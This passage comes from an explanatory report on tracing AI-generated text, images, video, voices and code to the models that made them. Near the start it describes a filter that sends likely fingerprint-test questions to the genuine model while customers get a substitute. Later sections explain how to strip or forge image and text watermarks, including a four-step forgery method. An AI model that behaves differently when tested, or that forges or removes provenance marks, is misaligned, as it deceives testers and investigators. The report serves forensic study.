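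A criminal seller may be able to pass a fingerprint test without training anything. In the same study, a simple filter that recognised likely test questions and sent them to the genuine model passed LLMmap 35–70% of the time when the genuine model and its substitute came from the same family. In those cases, the tester would correctly identify the model that answered her questions, while paying customers would be getting answers from the substitute.

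### From the laboratory to a scam email

Suppose an investigator has 30 short emails from a romance fraud. The victims were Polish, the fraudster probably translated the messages and edited some of them, and nobody knows what service produced them. Each of these facts makes her case less like the laboratory tests.

She can't use LLMmap, AdaptPrint or ZeroPrint because she has no model to query. She could run a style classifier on the emails, but it would have been trained on complete answers to ordinary chat questions. When White and colleagues kept only a chatbot's first reply, their score fell from 0.87 to 0.69. This suggests that short messages would make the classifier much less accurate, although the figure is for linking conversations rather than naming a model. If a person wrote the emails and used a model only to translate them, the classifier might correctly name the model but mislead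 her about who composed the fraud.

The hidden instructions and the list of candidate models would probably cause more trouble. A fraudster may tell the model to write like a lonely engineer with poor spelling, which would suppress the habits the classifier uses to identify it. The model may also be a private fine-tuned copy that is not on any list of candidates.

None of these studies measured accuracy on short, edited and translated messages from a criminal service whose model was known from other evidence. Model providers are in the best position to create a benchmark for this. Anthropic, for example, can match some published propaganda to the requests that produced it, so it could give researchers the published text and withhold the answers until they had made their predictions. The benchmark would also need text from other companies' models and from people, or a classifier could score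 perfectly by always answering "Claude".

Meanwhile, the investigator could build a small test for her own case. She would have each plausible model write similar emails under several likely sets of instructions, translate and shorten the emails, and see how often the classifier identified the right model. She should also include emails from models the classifier wasn't trained to recognize. If the classifier failed on these examples, she would have no reason to trust it on the real emails. Even if it succeeded, she would still have to defend her guesses about what the fraudster did, which is the difficulty Lund and Iyer identified with constructed cases.

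An investigator has a better chance of identifying the model behind a live chatbot, especially if she has obtained the chatbot's hidden instructions. She can then give the same instructions to each candidate model and compare the answers, which removes one of the main causes of error. AdaptPrint's accuracy of about 80% would be too low to prove which model a service uses, but it is high enough to help her decide which provider to ask for records first.

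## Tracing images, voices and code to the tool that made them

A deepfake victim usually has a picture or recording but no access to the model that made it, so the investigator has to work from the file. An image offers more evidence than a short email because it can contain a million pixels, all of which the generator may have computed. But social platforms shrink and compress uploaded files, which destroys much of this evidence.

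### Why image generators leave traces

Investigators could match photographs to cameras long before generative AI. Manufacturing flaws make each camera's sensor slightly different, so every camera leaves a faint, stable noise pattern in its pictures. *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes how researchers applied the same idea to early image generators. They removed the visible content from a generator's images, worked out the pattern that remained, and measured how closely a new image matched it. Different generators had clearly different patterns.

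Stable Diffusion, Flux and similar models also leave a trace because of how they build a picture. They first create a small, compressed version, which a component called a decoder expands to full size. A matching encoder does the reverse. If an investigator runs a picture through the encoder and then the decoder of the model that made it, the picture should change very little, while one from another source should change more.

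Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, turned this into a test called SpCon. It passes the picture through the encoder and decoder twice and records what changes each time. It then splits each change into 16 bands, from coarse shapes to fine detail, and compares the two changes in every band:

z = log(energy of the first change) − log(energy of the second change)

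Doing this separately for red, green and blue gives 48 numbers. The tester compares them with the numbers for 100 reference images from each candidate model.

An older method, AEDR, reduces the comparison to a single number for the whole image. It was almost perfect on untouched images, with an AUC above 0.99 for every model, but its AUC fell to 0.60 when the researchers shrank the images to seven-eighths of their width and height. SpCon scored 0.99 on the same shrunken images, although it had no reference images shrunk by that amount.

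When SpCon had to choose between seven models, it was right 99.8% of the time on untouched images and 87% of the time on images sent through Telegram, WeChat or Facebook. These are good results, but the prosecutor with the three undressing sites would face several difficulties that could make the test less accurate:

- Her pictures may have passed through many hands. SpCon's AUC was 0.98 after one edit, 0.86 after two and only 0.64 after three, so a picture that somebody had cropped, compressed and screenshotted might be nearly useless.
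- She needs the model's own encoder and decoder, which companies with closed models don't normally publish.
- SpCon can't reliably distinguish between models that share a decoder. If two sites had each fine-tuned Flux but kept its decoder, they would probably look the same.
- An undressing site starts from a real photograph. If it changes only the body and pastes the original face and background back in, much of the picture never came from the model.

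### Unfamiliar subjects and unfamiliar generators

*ImageAttributionBench* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test of existing classifiers. The team collected images from 31 generators, including 14 commercial ones such as Midjourney and several from Google and OpenAI, and trained each classifier to identify which generator made an image. Random guessing would have been right about 3% of the time.

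| Test images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 90.4% |
| Shrunk to half size | 80.5% |
| Moderately compressed (JPEG quality 65) | 45.8% |
| Heavily blurred | 19.4% |
| Untouched, but of subjects that weren't in the training images | 45.6% |
| Degraded and of unfamiliar subjects | 24.2% |

The drop for unfamiliar subjects is more surprising. Mou and colleagues trained the classifiers on pictures of a single subject, such as cats, and tested them on other subjects. One classifier trained on cats did fairly well on dogs but got worse as the subjects became less like cats. It had evidently learned how each generator draws cats, as well as the traces that generator leaves in all its pictures.

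No method performed well on both degraded images and unfamiliar subjects. Omni-DFA averaged 90% on degraded images of familiar subjects, but only 40% on clean images of unfamiliar ones. DNA-Det had the best result on unfamiliar subjects, 71%, which fell to 27% when the images were also degraded. An expert witness in an undressing case should therefore test her classifier on compressed pictures of people before she testifies, because a high score on clean pictures of bedrooms is weak evidence of how it would perform in the case.

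All 31 generators were on the classifiers' list, so these figures don't cover the open-set problem. According to *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), the few studies of that problem have mostly used an older and easier type of generator or identified only a model's general design.

*Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) shows that accuracy on known generators can be misleading. One earlier method named the right generator about 94% of the time when it had seen that generator in training, but its AUC for separating known generators from unknown ones was only 0.61, not much better than guessing. The paper's own method reached an AUC of 0.95 on the same task in the split where it was least accurate on known generators. It would still produce some false matches.

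*Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) searches a database of labelled images for the closest match instead of choosing from a fixed list of generators. A tester can add a new generator with a few examples, without retraining the whole system. This could suit the prosecutor because she doesn't need to know the model's name. She could buy pictures of an invented person from each of the three sites, label them by site, and check whether pictures from different sites match. If they did, the sites would probably share an upstream model, but this would still be weak evidence of a common operator.

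### Video

A video can carry traces of the tool that made it, both in each frame and in how the frames change. *SAGA* (Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on both. The classifier identified the source with 95% accuracy across real videos and 19 generators, even though its training for this task used only 0.5% of the labelled examples. It named the team that developed the generator with 98% accuracy, which may be enough for an investigator who wants to know which company to ask for records.

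SAGA's accuracy varied between generators. It recognised only 73% of videos from OpenAI's Sora, but the test may have included as few as 15 Sora videos, since every percentage given for Sora is a multiple of one-fifteenth. Kundu and colleagues show diagrams in which several generators missing from the training data form separate clusters. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often SAGA would recognise that a generator was new. Kundu and colleagues also warn that video compression can obscure or destroy a generator's traces.

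A method that needs no training did far worse on a different benchmark. In *Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (2026), the closest match in the database came from the right source only 20.5% of the time, though the paper reports that this is better than existing methods. An investigator with no labelled videos from the likely generators should expect results closer to this than to SAGA's 95%.

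### Removing the trace or copying another one

In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) used images from 12 generators to attack 14 methods for identifying which generator made an image. They tried to remove the generator's fingerprint so that the method would fail, and to forge one so that the method would attribute the image to a generator of their choice.

Removal often worked more than 80% of the time when the attacker fully understood the method, and more than 50% of the time when the attacker didn't. Some of the successful changes were ordinary edits. Yao called this "a real wake-up call" in a University of Edinburgh announcement, because many methods might fail as soon as somebody shared or edited an image.

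Forgery was harder, but half the generators were vulnerable to it, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. The most accurate methods were often easy to attack, and none was both accurate and robust against every kind of attacker. An expert who testifies that a picture matches a particular generator should therefore expect the defence to ask whether someone could have forged the match.

One possible solution is to keep part of the test secret. *SPRINT* (2025) hides some of the pixels and measures how well a program can reconstruct them. A secret key determines the task, so an attacker without the key can't tell which details to change. The method was right 99% of the time on 12 models that produced faces, and attacks designed to defeat it succeeded 1% of the time or less. These figures apply only to models on its list. Secrecy could also cause trouble in court, because the defence would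 want its own expert to examine the test, and anyone who learned the key might be able to defeat the test.

### Operation Overload and Flux

The best-known use of an image classifier in a propaganda investigation was in the study of Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that sends fake stories to journalists and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate. CheckFirst's 2025 report *Operation Overload*, produced with the research group Reset Tech, counted more than 700 emails and nearly 600 unique pieces of false content since September 2024. The campaign had impersonated more than 180 people and institutions, sometimes by faking their voices.

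WIRED reported in July 2025 that the researchers had used SightEngine, a commercial image-analysis tool, to check some of the images, which were presented as showing Muslim migrants rioting and starting fires in Berlin and Paris. The tool rated some of them 99% likely to have been made with Flux, a model from the German company Black Forest Labs. The researchers also produced similar-looking images by giving Flux prompts such as "angry Muslim men".

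The score is decent evidence for Flux, but because of the open-set problem, it doesn't mean the researchers had a 1% chance of being wrong. Their imitation adds little evidence, because other image models could probably have drawn the same scenes in the same style.

Black Forest Labs told WIRED that it had built in several safeguards, including provenance metadata that helps platforms recognise AI-generated content. But the images the researchers examined had no metadata. A platform may have stripped it during upload, or the propagandists may have removed it or run a downloadable version of Flux that never added it. In the last case, Black Forest Labs would have no account records to search.

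Investigators learned almost nothing new about the operator from the match. CheckFirst had already identified the campaign in 2024 from coordinated emails, posts on Telegram and X, and a network of websites the operator controlled. Recorded Future (2024), a threat intelligence company, noted that Microsoft was tracking the same operation as Storm-1679. ISD also followed the operation's changing tactics in social media posts. All of this would have linked the campaign's fakes even if they had been made without AI.

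Flux is also too widely used to identify anyone, since undressing sites use it. Tracing the images to Flux was more useful for explaining how a campaign could produce so many pictures and for showing which developer might be able to make misuse harder.

### What a watermark or signature proves

A developer can spare investigators much of this guesswork by marking its output in advance. The two best-known schemes are SynthID, Google's watermark, and C2PA, the industry standard for signed metadata, and they prove different things.

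For pictures, SynthID makes small changes to the pixels that people can't see but Google's detector can pick up. For text, it slightly alters the model's choice of words according to a secret key. Each choice looks normal, but over a long enough passage the preferred words appear more often than chance would explain. A positive result is strong evidence that a system using SynthID produced or edited the content. That system may not be Google's, because Google has let the chipmaker Nvidia use SynthID and has published the text version for other developers. An outside tester can't determine from the result which customer made the request, though Google might be able to from its account records.

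A valid C2PA signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed the record, but it doesn't prove that the record is true. A careless or dishonest key holder can sign a false statement, and so can someone who steals the key.

| Result | Reasonable conclusion | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID found | A system using SynthID probably made or edited the content | The customer, and how much of the content is AI-made |
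| Valid C2PA record that names a tool | The key's holder signed a statement that the tool was used | Whether the statement is true, and who used the tool |
| SynthID not found | Very little, unless the content is untouched and the tester suspects a model that always adds the mark | Whether another model or a person made it |
| No C2PA record | Almost nothing | Whether somebody removed the record |

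A missing mark means little because software can easily strip or replace C2PA metadata, as in the Storm-2139 case. SynthID is designed to survive common edits, but it can't identify output from a model that never applied it. Someone who runs an undressing site with an open model on their own server has no reason to add either mark.

### Borrowed watermarks

An attacker can also forge a model's watermark on content the model never made. This could make a real photograph look AI-generated, or make a company's model appear to have produced a sexual image of a child.

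Researchers have forged semantic watermarks, which a developer hides in the random noise from which an image model starts. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes two attacks on schemes called Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. In one, the attacker makes small changes to an ordinary picture until the detector finds the watermark in it. The other works like this:

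1. The attacker obtains a picture with the watermark.
2. He uses a different model to work backwards from the picture to an estimate of its starting noise, which contains the watermark.
3. He gives that noise to his own model with a new prompt.
4. The new picture shows whatever he asked for but also carries the watermark.

The attacker doesn't need access to the watermarked model. When Ruhr University Bochum announced this work in 2025, it warned that semantic watermarks, which researchers had considered especially robust, are easy to manipulate. The survey describes another attack that needs only one watermarked picture.

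Other watermarks have resisted forgery better. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) tested schemes for models that build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Forgery succeeded only in some cases where the attacker had full knowledge of the system, and it worked best when the attacker and the verifier used the same model. Attempts to remove the watermarks were much more successful.

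Text watermarks can be vulnerable to forgery too. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev sent many requests to a watermarked model and learned which words its watermark favoured, which let them write other text that passed as the model's output. The attack cost less than $50 and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. The paper came out before Google published SynthID's text version, so it doesn't show how hard SynthID would be to forge.

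The possibility of forgery limits how high the likelihood ratio can be, as it did with the copied header in Olympic Destroyer. If one in 200 of the relevant pictures from other sources carried a forged watermark, the ratio for a positive result couldn't be more than 200. The company that runs the model may be able to determine whether the watermark was forged by searching its records for the picture. If it keeps complete records and finds no request that produced the picture, forgery becomes much more likely.

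### Who has to mark AI output

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output as artificially generated in a way that software can read. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, though the European Commission had proposed a later deadline for systems already on the market. A code of practice explains how companies can comply. As Wang and colleagues note, Meta announced in July 2026 that it would follow the code. California also requires the providers covered by its law to mark provenance and offer the public a detection tool.

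The EU rule is of limited help for attribution because it requires marks to show that AI made the content, but not which model did. A company could comply by using the same mark as its competitors. In practice, many companies' marks carry more information. Google adds SynthID to its models' pictures, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe and Google attach C2PA records to at least some AI-generated images.

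The marking rule will probably make it easier to trace content from ordinary users of large services. An anonymous operator who already breaks the law by selling sexual deepfakes is unlikely to obey it, and anyone who downloads an open model may be able to switch the mark off. As more lawful content carries marks, an unmarked fake might become slightly more suspicious. For now, so many old files and files with their marks removed are circulating that a missing mark is little reason for suspicion.

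### Voices

Many speech systems use one model to turn text into a plan of the sound and another, called a vocoder, to turn the plan into audio. Developers can combine models from different makers, so two companies' systems may share a vocoder and leave similar traces, as image generators with a shared decoder can. Pindrop was therefore sensible to say that the Biden robocall came from ElevenLabs or a system with similar components.

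STOPA, a dataset that Firc and colleagues published in 2025, lets researchers study the parts of a speech system separately. It contains about 700,000 recordings from 13 systems, which combine eight models for planning the sound with six vocoders. Researchers can train a classifier on some combinations and test it on others. Recognising a familiar vocoder in an unfamiliar system is useful, but it does not identify the company that sold the voice.

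Operation Overload shows how hard it can be to trace a fake voice to the tool that made it. Its operators faked the voices of real journalists and public figures and spread the clips on social media. Platforms may compress the audio, and the operators may add music or real footage, so a classifier's results on clean recordings from known systems would be a poor guide to its accuracy on these clips. If the likely supplier is a commercial service, its account records would probably be much better evidence, as they were at ElevenLabs.

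### Code and the Specter rootkit

Code can also contain clues to the model that wrote it. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), Bisztray and colleagues trained a classifier on C programs. It picked the right model out of five about 95% of the time and distinguished two closely related OpenAI models with nearly 98% accuracy. But every program came straight from a model the classifier had been trained to recognize. Attackers may combine a model's code with their own and other people's. They also usually give victims a compiled program, which lacks the comments and layout of the source code.

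The security researchers at Cisco Talos had something better than a compiled program when they studied Specter. Specter is a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's activity deep inside a computer's operating system. A Chinese-speaking group that Talos calls UAT-10147 used it on Linux servers, as part of a business that manipulates search results for money. Talos examined Specter's source code and concluded with medium confidence that the group had written it with a combination of AI and human expertise. It gave three reasons:

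- The code opens with a neat list of features, each with a technical explanation, which reads like an answer to a prompt.
- More than ten sections have decorative dividers of identical width, and the comments explain basic ideas that somebody able to write a rootkit would already know.
- The code includes three ways of doing one job, labelled "Method 1", "Method 2" and "Method 3", where Talos would expect a person to pick the best one.

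None of these clues is conclusive. People who publish or sell code also write feature lists and explain their code to readers, and a programmer can paste the same divider everywhere. The program might also include three methods because different versions of Linux may need different ones. The Windows version of the group's related backdoor contains a table of settings for 13 versions of Windows, so its author evidently cared about compatibility. The clues aren't independent either, since all three could have come from one well-documented public program that the group copied.

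Other evidence makes AI assistance more likely. Two of the group's other tools contain traces of the folders where they were built, and several of those folders are inside one called "AI". The group had no obvious reason to plant that name, so it is arguably better evidence than the tidy comments, although it concerns different programs. In a companion post, Talos also expressed moderate-to-high confidence that the group used AI agents to refine its attacks and fix problems as they arose. Medium confidence about Specter therefore seems fair.

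Talos doesn't say which model helped write Specter, and the three clues wouldn't identify it. Many coding models write long explanations and offer several methods, and many also write wordy log messages like those in COINBAIT. To identify the model, Talos would need a suitable classifier, an API key or a model provider's records.

Separate evidence about people comes from folder names in some of the group's search-fraud malware, which mention "x神", or "xshen". Talos has medium confidence that these components are associated with a person or persona of that name. But the malware is sold to criminals, and one folder name describes a custom version, so xshen could be the supplier rather than the person who broke into the servers. The folder names also don't show who wrote Specter, a different program.

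An investigator should also not use the AI-like style to link Specter to another group's malware, because two strangers who asked the same model for a rootkit might get the same neat dividers and the same three methods.
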